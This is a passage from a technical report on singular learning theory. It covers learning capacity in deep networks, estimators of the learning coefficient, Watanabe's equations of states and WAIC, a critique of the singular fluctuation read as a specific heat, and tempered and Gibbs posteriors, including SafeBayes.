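At $n = n_0/10$ the capacity is less than 1% of $d/2$. It reaches a quarter of $d/2$ at $n = n_0$ and 83% at $n = 10n_0$. While $n$ is well below $n_0$, predictions depend on the prior, and one more example hardly changes them.

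Discrete parameters instead freeze when data are plentiful. In a second example, each component of the mean must be a whole number and $\sigma^2 = 15$. With far fewer than 15 examples, the uncertainty in the mean is much wider than the gap between whole numbers, and the capacity is near $d/2$. The capacity falls to zero when there are far more than 15 examples, because only one whole number remains plausible for each component. This is closer to the quantum case, where freezing is also caused by a gap between allowed values.

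Singularities also lower the capacity. One example is a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates, with three free parameters: the two rates and the share of one species. For 100 observations from an even mixture with rates 1 and 10, the capacity is 1.5, which is $d/2$. If only one species is present, it drops to 0.61. LaMont and Wiggins attribute the drop to the model effectively having one parameter, which would suggest a capacity of $1/2$. The large-sample limit may well be higher. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives $\lambda = 3/4$ for two-component mixtures of Gaussian or Poisson distributions when the truth has a single component.

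Physicists and systems biologists had already called such mixtures "sloppy", meaning that they predict well although the data leave many of their parameters poorly determined. The usual test is whether the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix spread over many orders of magnitude, but that spread depends on the units of the parameters. LaMont and Wiggins propose calling a model sloppy when its learning capacity is below $d/2$, a criterion that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

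### Measurements on deep networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured this quantity in deep networks. For image data, they trained networks on between 200 and 50,000 examples and recorded how the test loss fell. At each sample size they drew four random data sets, split each into five parts and held out each part in turn. For each held-out part they trained five networks from different starting weights, for a total of 100 networks per sample size. Because differentiating the loss curve directly would have amplified its noise, they assumed that $C$ is an S-shaped function of $\log n$, integrated it to obtain a loss curve, and fitted that curve to the measurements.

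The table gives capacities at the largest sample size, which was 2 million for the text data and 50,000 for the rest.

| Network | Data | Weights | Capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST (odd or even digits) | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST (odd or even digits) | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
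| Wide-ResNet (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| RNN (recurrent) | WikiText-2 (text) | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | WikiText-2 (text) | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

A regular model in its asymptotic range would show 50% in the last column. Even with the wide error bars for MNIST, every network is far below that. The capacity also depends on the task. On synthetic data, the same fully connected network had a capacity of 1,117 when the inputs varied in many directions and 70 when they varied in very few.

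Chen and colleagues report that the capacity levels off at both small and large sample sizes, which they call freezing. With little data, different architectures have the same capacity. On the upper plateau, the reducible part of the loss falls only as $1/n$, so they advise looking for a better architecture there instead of collecting more data. The evidence for the upper plateau is mixed. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off at both ends whatever the measurements, although a polynomial fit gave similar estimates. AllCNN and the LSTM had not levelled off at the largest sample sizes. When the team instead used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which samples weights by adding random noise to gradient steps, they found much larger capacities and no upper plateau on CIFAR-10.

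Their most striking claim concerns double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. Chen and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 10 to 100 hidden units on MNIST and plotted test loss against capacity instead of the number of weights. The second descent disappeared, and the loss rose with capacity at every sample size except 50,000, where the slope was not significantly different from zero. But 50,000 is also the sample size at which they show double descent in the number of weights, so the direct comparison uses the one case without a significant slope. Capacity and test loss are also not independent measurements, because the capacity comes from the slope of the loss curve. If two networks have the same best achievable loss and both follow $L(w_0) + C/n$, the one with the larger capacity must have the larger test loss. Chen and colleagues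 say that theory leads them to expect a monotonic relation.

Across architectures, the link with test loss is weaker. Kendall's $\tau$ compares how capacity and loss order each pair of models, and runs from $-1$ for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.40 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, which Chen and colleagues describe as good correlation. Without ties, 0.22 means that the model with the larger capacity had the larger loss in 61% of pairs. On WikiText-2, $\tau$ was $-0.03$, and the LSTM had a lower loss than the RNN despite having more than twice its capacity.

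Chen and colleagues also equate the measured capacity with $\lambda$ and recommend their procedure as a practical way to compute it. The equation holds for Bayesian predictions in the limit of many examples, whereas they averaged the losses of separately trained networks at finite $n$. A plateau doesn't prove that the limit is near. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $h_i$ and a Gaussian prior of precision $\epsilon$, they derive

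$$C = \frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{nh_i}{nh_i+\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, ten directions of curvature 1 and a thousand of curvature $10^{-8}$, the capacity stays between 4.99 and 5.05 from a thousand examples to a million, although $\lambda$ is 505. The plateau reflects only the directions that the data have resolved so far. A finite-sample capacity is not always a lower bound on $\lambda$ either, since LaMont and Wiggins found regular models whose capacity exceeds $d/2$ at small $n$. Chen and colleagues also measured the capacity of random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which they note that $\lambda$ is undefined.

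### Estimating λ from fluctuations

Varying $\beta$ at fixed $n$ gives a more direct route to $\lambda$. The derivative of $U$ with respect to $\beta$ is minus the posterior variance of the energy, so

$$C = \frac{dU}{dT} = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(H).$$

One sampling run at a single temperature is therefore enough to measure the heat capacity. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proposed this expression as an estimator of $\lambda$, with $\beta = c/\log n$ for a constant $c$. At $\beta = 1$ the randomness of the data shifts the average to $\lambda + \nu'(1)$, where $\nu'$ is the derivative of the singular fluctuation (the quantity that Plummer, confusingly, calls the specific heat). Lowering $\beta$ as $n$ grows removes the shift, and Imai proved that the estimate converges to $\lambda$.

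The estimator converges slowly, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Going from a million examples to a trillion reduces the error by only 29%. Imai tested the estimator on a two-component Gaussian mixture with $\lambda = 0.75$, running 1,000 simulations at each sample size. The average estimate fell from 0.835 at 50 examples to 0.764 at 1,000, but the standard deviation stayed near 0.14. Averaging estimates over many simulated data sets reduces this spread, provided one knows the true distribution and can draw from it.

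The law $U = E_0 + \lambda T$ leads to another estimator, which Lau and colleagues use around the weights $w^*$ of a trained network:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\langle L_n\rangle_\beta - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The angle brackets denote a posterior average, here with an added pull towards $w^*$ so that the sampler stays nearby. The mean energy at this temperature is also Watanabe's model-selection criterion WBIC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) puts the bias of the estimate at order $1/\log(n\beta)$. A larger $n\beta$ reduces this bias but slows the sampler's movement. If $n\beta$ is too small, the sampler can cross into another basin, and the estimate is then no longer local.

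Takio and Suzuki replace the baseline $L_n(w^*)$ with the training loss of the averaged Bayesian predictions at $\beta = 1$. In simulations with a normal model and a Poisson mixture, they report that their estimator has less bias and variance than Imai's.

The variance needs no baseline, because adding a constant to the loss leaves it unchanged. This helps during training, when the current weights may not be at a minimum. But researchers usually evaluate a large network's loss on small random batches, and batch noise inflates the variance. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, corrects for this by evaluating the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled set of weights, estimating the noise from the spread among these evaluations, and subtracting it. In a toy test with $K = u^2$ and $n\beta = 10^4$, noise raised the estimate to 6.83,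 and the correction brought it down to 0.58, close to the true $\lambda$ of $1/2$.

For $K = u^2v^2$, which also has $\lambda = 1/2$, the corrected estimate was 0.43. Most of the shortfall from 1/2 comes from the slow logarithmic correction for $m = 2$ rather than from noise, since Cai calculates that even exact sampling would give about 0.425 at this temperature. By Cai's expansion for a sampler centred on the crossing point, the value would reach 0.49 only once $n\beta$ exceeded $10^{41}$.

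Cai also followed five small networks as they learned MNIST. After 40 passes through the data, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. From then until pass 100, the uncorrected value kept falling, from 801 to 559, while the corrected value rose from 180 to 228. This rise may not reflect a rise in $\lambda$, because the variance estimator returns a positive number even on a linear slope, which has no minimum and no curvature. That number depends on how tightly the sampler is held in place. When Cai removed the linear part of the loss variation, the change from a fall to a rise disappeared.

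## Fluctuations and the equations linking training and test error

The law $U = E_0 + \lambda T$ leaves out the randomness of the data. The posterior partly fits the noise in its training set, so its loss is lower on the training examples than on new ones. This gap depends on the singular fluctuation $\nu(\beta)$.

### Four errors

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, compares two ways to predict. Bayes prediction averages $p(x|w)$ over the posterior and uses the averaged distribution. Gibbs prediction draws one parameter from the posterior and uses it alone, and its error is the average over such draws. Fresh data give the generalization errors:

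$$B_g = E_X\left[\log\frac{q(X)}{E_w[p(X|w)]}\right], \qquad G_g = E_w\,E_X\left[\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X|w)}\right].$$

Here $E_w$ averages over the posterior at inverse temperature $\beta$, and $E_X$ averages over fresh data. The training errors $B_t$ and $G_t$ replace $E_X$ with an average over the $n$ training examples. Each error is a loss minus the loss of the true distribution. A training error can be negative, because a fitted model can have a lower loss than the true distribution on the training data.

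Suppose that some parameter reproduces the true distribution. Watanabe proves that, as $n$ grows, $n$ times each error has an expected value that tends to a simple combination of $\lambda$ and $\nu$:

| | Training examples | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $(\lambda-\nu)/\beta - \nu$ | $(\lambda-\nu)/\beta + \nu$ |
| Gibbs | $\lambda/\beta - \nu$ | $\lambda/\beta + \nu$ |

In a regular model with one parameter, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are both $1/2$. With 100 examples and $\beta = 1$, Bayes prediction then has an expected error of 0.005 on fresh data and −0.005 on the training examples. Gibbs prediction has expected errors of 0.01 and 0, respectively.

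In either row, moving from training examples to fresh data adds $2\nu$. In either column, moving from Bayes to Gibbs adds $\nu/\beta$. Eliminating $\nu$ gives two relations, which Watanabe calls equations of states. They hold up to terms smaller than $1/n$:

$$E[B_g]-E[B_t] = 2\beta\,(E[G_t]-E[B_t]), \qquad E[G_g]-E[G_t] = 2\beta\,(E[G_t]-E[B_t]).$$

### One variance behind both gaps

A rough argument explains why the two gaps are proportional. Write $\ell_i(w) = \log p(X_i|w)$ for the log-likelihood of one example, and add up the posterior variances of all of them:

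$$V = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_\beta(\ell_i).$$

Watanabe calls $V$ the functional variance, and $\nu(\beta)$ is the limit of $\frac{\beta}{2}E[V]$.

The Bayes and Gibbs errors differ because the Bayes error uses the logarithm of an averaged probability, while the Gibbs error averages the logarithm. When $\ell_i$ varies little, the difference is about half its variance. Summed over all $n$ examples, the difference is about $V/2$, whose expectation tends to $\nu/\beta$.

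The gap between training and fresh data can be derived by giving each example $i$ its own inverse temperature $\beta_i$. The derivative of the posterior mean of $\ell_i$ with respect to $\beta_i$ is $\mathrm{Var}_\beta(\ell_i)$, by the same calculation that expresses a heat capacity as a variance. Removing example $i$ from the training set lowers $\beta_i$ from $\beta$ to zero, which lowers its mean log-likelihood by about $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(\ell_i)$. The removed example is then equivalent to a fresh one. The total mean log-likelihood of the training examples is therefore higher than that of the same number of fresh examples by about $\beta V$, which tends to $2\nu$.

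Watanabe's proof does not rely on this shortcut. It resolves the singularities, shows that the noise in the rescaled loss approaches a Gaussian process, and then integrates by parts. Integrating over the Gaussian noise gives the equations of states. Integrating over the loss gives another relation:

$$nG_g + nG_t \to \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The sum converges to this value in probability, so it is nearly the same for almost every large data set, even though each of the two errors still varies from one data set to the next.

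### How well the name fits

In physics, an equation of state such as the ideal gas law relates bulk quantities (pressure, volume and temperature) without tracking individual molecules. Watanabe gave his relations the same name because they hold for any true distribution, model and prior, and for any singularities. One can use these relations without knowing $\lambda$ or where the singularities are.

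But physical equations of state differ from one substance to another. Physicists learn about the forces between the molecules of a dense gas from how it departs from the ideal gas law. Watanabe's equations are the same for every model, so, as he notes, we can't learn about the singularities from them. In this respect they are more like the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates a system's response to a small disturbance to its spontaneous fluctuations, whatever the system is made of. The relation for $G_g + G_t$ does depend on the model, since it contains $\lambda$.

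"Any true distribution" also needs a qualification, because the 2007 proof assumes that the model can represent the truth. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) extends the equations to models that cannot, if the best parameter is unique and the expected loss curves upward around it. In this case $\lambda = d/2$ and $\nu = \frac12\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, where $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at the best parameter and $I$ is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself. Watanabe concludes that the equations apply without any condition on the truth, but his two cases leave out singular models that cannot represent the truth. His later survey includes them, but only when they satisfy the relatively finite variance condition.

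### Estimating test error with WAIC

The equations have a practical use because the right-hand sides contain only training errors. The true distribution is unknown, so nobody can compute these errors themselves, but the unknown part cancels from every difference. That leaves an estimate of the Bayes loss on fresh data, which Watanabe calls the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC):

$$\mathrm{WAIC} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log E_w[p(X_i|w)] + \frac{\beta}{n}V.$$

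One set of posterior samples is enough to compute both terms. A second version replaces the Bayes training loss with the Gibbs training loss and estimates what the Gibbs loss would be on fresh data.

If a regular model contains the true distribution, $\beta V$ tends to $d$, the penalty in Akaike's information criterion (AIC). If it does not, $\beta V$ tends to $\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, the penalty in Takeuchi's criterion. Takeuchi's formula cannot be used for a singular model because $J$ has no inverse, but $V$ is still well defined. WAIC also matches leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others, up to a difference smaller than order $1/n$. WAIC and the free energy measure different things, and the model with the lowest free energy is in general not the one that predicts best.

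Watanabe tested WAIC in 2007 on reduced-rank regression, a linear network that maps six inputs to six outputs through $H$ hidden units. The true map had rank 3, the noise had standard deviation 0.1, and each of 25 training sets contained 500 examples. He sampled the posterior at $\beta = 1$ with the Metropolis method, keeping 2,000 parameters per run. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the training sets, with WAIC on the same scale as the errors.

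| $H$ | Weights | Theory, $\lambda/n$ | Bayes generalization error | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 ± 0.0074 | 0.0251 ± 0.0069 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 ± 0.0077 | 0.0272 ± 0.0082 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 ± 0.0084 | 0.0302 ± 0.0087 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 ± 0.0088 | 0.0314 ± 0.0098 |

The measured errors are within about 5% of the theoretical values. With six hidden units, the regular formula $d/2n$ predicts 0.072, twice the true figure. Networks with one or two hidden units cannot represent the true map, and their errors were far larger, at 6.22 and 3.01. WAIC estimated them at 6.21 and 2.99.

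On average WAIC is 9% to 12% too low in the table, and its standard deviation is several times the difference between neighbouring values of $H$. Some of this follows from the theory. At $\beta = 1$, WAIC on the error scale is $2G_t - B_t$, and Watanabe's results imply that

$$nB_g + n(2G_t - B_t) \to 2\lambda$$

in probability. A training set that happens to produce a bad predictor therefore also produces a WAIC that is too low, by about the same amount. The table fits this pattern. In each row the two averages add up to $2\lambda/n$ within 4%, and the two standard deviations are similar. WAIC is accurate on average over data sets, but for a single data set it errs in the wrong direction. Leave-one-out cross-validation must have the same weakness when $n$ is large, since the two agree so closely.

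### Is the singular fluctuation a specific heat?

The heat capacity of a posterior is $\beta^2$ times the variance of its energy, and $\nu$ is also built from variances of log-likelihoods. Plummer argues that the two are the same, so that $\nu$ is the specific heat of Bayesian learning. In the revision of March 2026, a corollary states that at $\beta = 1$, $\nu$ is half the second derivative of $\beta F = -\log Z$. The proof depends on this step:

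$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}(\ell_i) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\Big).$$

The equality holds only if the covariances between different examples add up to zero. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) study the full covariance matrix in *The Loss Kernel*. The functional variance $V$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, whereas the variance of the energy is the sum of all its entries. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and modular division, they found that covariances between examples from different tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. So the off-diagonal terms are not negligible in general.

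They do not vanish in the simplest regular model either. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the model's only parameter is the mean, with a flat prior. At $\beta = 1$ the posterior is a bell curve around the sample mean $\bar X$ with variance $1/n$. Moving the parameter from $\bar X$ to $\bar X + \delta$ changes the log-likelihood of example $i$ by

$$(X_i - \bar X)\,\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2.$$

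The first term dominates for a single example. Its variance is $(X_i - \bar X)^2/n$, so the variances for the separate examples add up to about 1. In the total log-likelihood, however, the first terms cancel because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. An upward shift improves the fit to examples above the mean and worsens the fit to those below it. This leaves $-\frac n2\delta^2$, whose variance is exactly $1/2$. The covariances that Plummer drops therefore add up to about $-1/2$.

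Watanabe's definition gives $\nu = 1/2$ here, half the sum of the separate variances, while Plummer's corollary gives $1/4$. The corollary also has the wrong sign, because the second derivative of $-\log Z$ is minus the variance of the energy. Plummer's formula for the specific heat, earlier in the paper, has the correct sign. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) lists the heat capacity and the WAIC penalty as separate quantities but still describes $\nu$ as the curvature of the free energy.

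### The heat capacity when the data stay fixed

Watanabe's results do give the correct relation. The mean energy $U$ is $n$ times the Gibbs training loss, so its average over data sets, for large $n$, is

$$E[U] = nL(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} - \nu(\beta).$$

The term $\lambda/\beta$ is the thermal energy $\lambda T$ of the previous section, and $-\nu$ is the energy saved by fitting noise. Since $C = dU/dT = -\beta^2\,dU/d\beta$, differentiating gives

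$$E[C] = \lambda + \beta^2\nu'(\beta).$$

This step assumes that the limit of the derivatives is the derivative of the limit, which the convergence of $U$ alone does not guarantee. If the assumption holds, the heat capacity depends on how $\nu$ changes with temperature but not on the value of $\nu$.

In a regular model that contains the truth, $\nu$ is $d/2$ at every temperature, so the derivative is zero and $C$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ all equal $d/2$. The specific-heat reading gives the right number here, but Plummer's corollary does not, because it has an extra factor of one half.

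$C$ and $\nu$ can differ when the model is wrong. If the Gaussian model still has variance 1 but the data have variance 4, the deviations $X_i - \bar X$ are twice as large, so the separate variances add up to about 4 and $\nu$ is 2. The deviations still cancel in the total, so the heat capacity stays at $1/2$, as it would for any data.

A singular model can differ even when it contains the truth. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $a^2+b^2$, the prior on $(a,b)$ is uniform on a disc around the origin, and the true mean is zero. Only $a = b = 0$ reproduces the truth. The excess loss is $\frac12(a^2+b^2)^2$, which has no curvature at the origin, and $\lambda$ is $1/2$ instead of $d/2 = 1$. The area where $a^2+b^2$ is below $u$ is proportional to $u$, so the prior on the mean is flat over non-negative values. The posterior of the mean is a Gaussian cut off at zero, and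 $\nu$ reduces to an integral that is easy to evaluate numerically. At $\beta = 1$, $\nu$ is 0.202 and $\nu'$ is 0.014, so the formula gives a heat capacity of 0.514. Averaging the variance of the energy directly gives the same value, so differentiating the limit is justified in this example.

| Model and data, at $\beta=1$ | $\lambda$ | $\nu$ | Sum of variances, $V$ | Heat capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
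| Mean $w$, data variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean $w$, data variance 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mean $a^2+b^2$, true mean 0, data variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

In all three rows the heat capacity is close to $\lambda$, while $\nu$ varies by a factor of ten.

### Plummer's experiments

Plummer also tested the interpretation by sampling posteriors at seven values of $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2. One model was a mixture of two Gaussians with unknown means and mixing weight, fitted to 200 examples from an equal mixture with means $-1$ and 1 and standard deviation 1. As $\beta$ rose, the estimate of $\nu$ fell smoothly, as did the posterior variance of the share of examples assigned to each component. The other model was a reduced-rank regression with eight inputs, six outputs and rank 2, also fitted to 200 examples. Its estimate of $\nu$ fell along with the posterior variances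 of the coefficient matrix's overall size and effective rank. Plummer takes this as evidence that $\nu$ acts as a thermodynamic response coefficient.

Neither experiment can distinguish $\nu$ from the heat capacity $C$. The true mixture has two distinct components, so the model is regular there, apart from label swapping, and has three parameters. In the regression, the fitted rank equals the true rank, so the redundant directions form a smooth set and the model behaves like a regular one with 25 parameters, 24 for the matrix and one for the noise level. Therefore $\nu$, $\lambda$ and $C$ all equal 1.5 in the mixture and 12.5 in the regression at every temperature when $n$ is large.

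The theory thus doesn't predict a falling $\nu$ for large samples. Plummer's two estimators don't explain the fall either. One multiplies the sum of separate variances by $\beta^2/2$ instead of the $\beta/2$ in Watanabe's definition, so it should rise in proportion to $\beta$. The other uses the variance of the total and should stay constant at half the correct value. Only the sum of variances without a prefactor should fall, as $1/\beta$. Either 200 examples are too few to reach the large-sample limit (the mixture's two components overlap so much that its density has a single peak), or the plotted curves leave out the prefactor.

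The other variances fall along with the estimate, but this is also weak evidence, because in a large sample from a regular model the posterior variance of almost any smooth quantity falls as $1/\beta$. Plummer also compared the gap between training and test error with $2\nu/n$ on 20 data sets and found that they agreed within sampling error. This comparison tests Watanabe's equation of state, which doesn't depend on the specific-heat interpretation.

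Plummer is right that WAIC's penalty measures fluctuations rather than counting parameters. The singular fluctuation $\nu$ is a response coefficient, as heat capacity is, but it measures the response to a different change. Heat capacity describes how the total energy responds when the weight of every example changes together, while $\nu$ adds up how much each example's log-likelihood responds to a change in that example's own weight. This is why $\nu$ controls overfitting, which is the advantage an example gains from having been in the training set. Using the variance of the total log-likelihood to compute WAIC would therefore give the wrong penalty. In the Gaussian model with data of variance 4, it would give $1/2$, while the correct penalty $V$ is 4.

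## Tempered and Gibbs posteriors

Watanabe's formulas for training and test error hold at every inverse temperature $\beta$, but Bayes' rule uses only $\beta = 1$. Statisticians often lower $\beta$ when they distrust their model, and deep-learning researchers often raise it because their networks then predict better. The two groups have different goals and don't always temper the same distribution.

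### Tempered, cold and Gibbs posteriors

A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to the power $\beta$. A cold posterior, in the strict sense, raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$, with temperature $T < 1$. A Gibbs posterior can use any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood. Below, $r_n(w)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples.

| Distribution | Density, up to a constant |
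|---|---|
| Tempered posterior | $\varphi(w)\,e^{-\beta H(w)}$ |
| Cold posterior | $\varphi(w)^{1/T}\,e^{-H(w)/T}$ |
| Gibbs posterior | $\varphi(w)\,e^{-\beta n r_n(w)}$ |

The tempered posterior is therefore the Gibbs posterior for one particular loss. Many papers call $\beta$ the learning rate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) call it the temperature, so their low temperatures are high temperatures in this report.

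A Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ has density proportional to $e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$. Raising this density to the power $1/T$ gives another Gaussian, up to normalization, with variance $\sigma^2T$. A cold posterior at $T = 0.1$ with prior variance 1 is therefore the same as the tempered posterior at $\beta = 10$ with prior variance 0.1. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat tempering the prior as a rescaling in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*. For other priors, tempering can also change the prior's shape. The square of a Cauchy density, for example, has much lighter tails than any rescaled Cauchy.

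### The Gibbs variational principle

The Boltzmann distribution minimizes average energy minus $T$ times entropy. The Gibbs posterior $p_\beta$, with normalizing constant $Z$, does the same when $n r_n$ is the energy and entropy is measured relative to the prior. For any distribution $\rho$ over parameters, averaging $\log(\rho/\varphi) = \log(\rho/p_\beta) - \beta n r_n - \log Z$ over $\rho$, dividing by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

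$$E_\rho[n r_n] + \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\varphi) = -\frac1\beta\log Z + \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\rho = p_\beta$. The Gibbs posterior therefore minimizes the expected loss plus the temperature $1/\beta$ times the divergence from the prior, and the minimum value is the free energy.

For a coin with seven heads in ten tosses, a uniform prior and $\beta = 1$, setting $\rho$ to the prior gives a mean energy of 10 and zero divergence, so their sum is 10. If $\rho$ is instead uniform over biases from 0.5 to 0.9, the sum is $6.47 + 0.92 \approx 7.38$. The posterior gives the smallest possible sum, 7.19.

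### PAC-Bayes bounds and belief updating

The same objective appears when one asks for a guarantee on fresh data instead of starting from Bayes' rule. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for probably approximately correct) give such a guarantee for every distribution $\rho$ at once. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and write $R(w)$ for its average on fresh data. For a fixed $w$, Hoeffding's lemma limits how far the training loss can stray below $R$:

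$$E\big[e^{\beta n(R(w)-r_n(w))}\big] \le e^{\beta^2 n/8}.$$

This still holds after averaging over the prior. By Markov's inequality, the prior average of the exponential exceeds $e^{\beta^2n/8}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The variational principle, applied with $n(r_n - R)$ as the energy, then turns the bound on the prior average into a bound on every $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

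$$E_\rho[R] \le E_\rho[r_n] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\varphi) + \log(1/\delta)}{\beta n} + \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

Only the training loss and the divergence depend on $\rho$, and the Gibbs posterior minimizes their sum. Olivier Catoni developed bounds of this type for classification, and Tong Zhang developed a version for log-likelihoods.

The bound also gives a preferred temperature, since for a given divergence its right side is smallest at $\beta = \sqrt{8(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.1. One has to fix $\beta$ before seeing the data, or accept a slightly looser bound to try several values. The minimizing $\beta$ gives the best guarantee that holds for any data distribution, but a larger one may well predict better on the data at hand.

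Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) derive the Gibbs posterior from a requirement on how beliefs are updated. Suppose an analyst wants to learn a median and has no model of the data, only the loss $|x-w|$. Updating on one batch of data and then on another should give the same beliefs as updating on both together. The exponential form meets this requirement because the exponential of a sum of losses is the product of their exponentials. They argue that, under this requirement, the penalty for moving away from the prior must be the KL divergence.

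However, coherence does not determine $\beta$. A squared loss in centimetres is 10,000 times the same loss in metres, so its $\beta$ must be 10,000 times smaller to give the same posterior. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because the model fixes the scale of the log-likelihood.

### Concentration at higher temperature

Even with a likelihood, a power below 1 has a technical advantage. Log-likelihoods are unbounded, so Hoeffding's lemma does not apply, but for $0<\beta<1$ an exact identity takes its place:

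$$E\left[\left(\frac{p(X|w)}{q(X)}\right)^{\beta}\right] = \int p(x|w)^\beta q(x)^{1-\beta}\,dx = e^{-(1-\beta)D_\beta(w)}.$$

Here $D_\beta$ is the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that is zero only when the model at $w$ matches the true distribution $q$. Repeating the PAC-Bayes argument gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$(1-\beta)\,E_w[D_\beta(w)] \le \frac1n\left(-\log\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-\beta nK_n(w)}\,dw + \log\frac1\delta\right),$$

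where $E_w$ averages over the tempered posterior and $K_n$ is the training loss in excess of the true distribution's. If the model contains the truth, the integral contributes about $\lambda\log n$. The tempered posterior's average divergence from the truth is then at most about $\lambda\log n/((1-\beta)n)$.

This argument needs only enough prior mass near the truth. At $\beta = 1$ the left side is zero, so the bound is trivial. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, give a counterexample in which the ordinary posterior also needs a limit on the model's complexity. The difference matters mostly in models with infinitely many parameters, where checking such a limit can be hard. For some heavy-tailed priors in density estimation and regression, Bhattacharya and colleagues prove near-optimal rates for the tempered posterior, while the ordinary posterior's behaviour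 is unresolved.

*Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) credits Walker and Hjort with the first consistency result of this kind and Zhang with the first rates. A theorem in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (2024) contains the explicit factor $4\beta/(1-\beta)$, which also diverges as $\beta$ approaches 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues extend the analysis to models that do not contain the truth, where the posterior contracts towards the best available parameter. Levine cites Alquier and Ridgway, who also prove that tempered posteriors concentrate and who study variational approximations.

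### SafeBayes

A more practical reason to raise the temperature is that the model may be wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) construct a regression problem in which ordinary Bayesian learning fails. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1 and $y$ is Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The model averages over polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the noise has the same variance at every $x$.

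The best prediction is a flat line at zero. The model contains this line, and the prior gives it substantial weight. But with 100 data points the ordinary posterior overfits badly, and in similar experiments its weight moves to increasingly complex models as data accumulate. The model performs very well when fitted only to the points away from the origin, even though the points at the origin lie exactly on the flat line.

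The failure comes from mixing curves that agree at $x = 0$ and disagree elsewhere. The mixture is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, like the data, so it can have a better log loss than any single member of the model even though its members are poor regression curves. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression and grant that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

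Their method, SafeBayes, removes the reward for mixing. For each candidate $\beta$, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the examples so far, and records the average log loss of single posterior draws on the next example. It then selects the $\beta$ with the lowest total loss. In terms of the four errors, this is a sequential version of Gibbs prediction. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes gives $\beta \approx 0.4$ and nearly removes the overfitting. In the related ridge-regression experiments, estimating $\beta$ by Bayesian methods does not regularize nearly enough. The polynomial example is artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave this way.

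The theory behind SafeBayes relies on a condition that Ng and colleagues also discuss:

$$E\left[\left(\frac{p(X|w)}{p(X|w_0)}\right)^{\beta}\right] \le 1 \quad\text{for all } w,$$

where $w_0$ is the best parameter. At $\beta = 1$ it holds when the model is right, and in many wrong models it holds only below some critical $\beta$. Take the Gaussian model with variance 1 and unknown mean, and let the data have mean zero and variance 4. The expectation is then $\exp(2\beta^2w^2 - \beta w^2/2)$, so the condition holds exactly when $\beta \le 1/4$.

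### What β does to predictions

For large $n$, Watanabe's formula puts the expected error of Bayes prediction at

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu(\beta)}{\beta} + \nu(\beta)\right).$$

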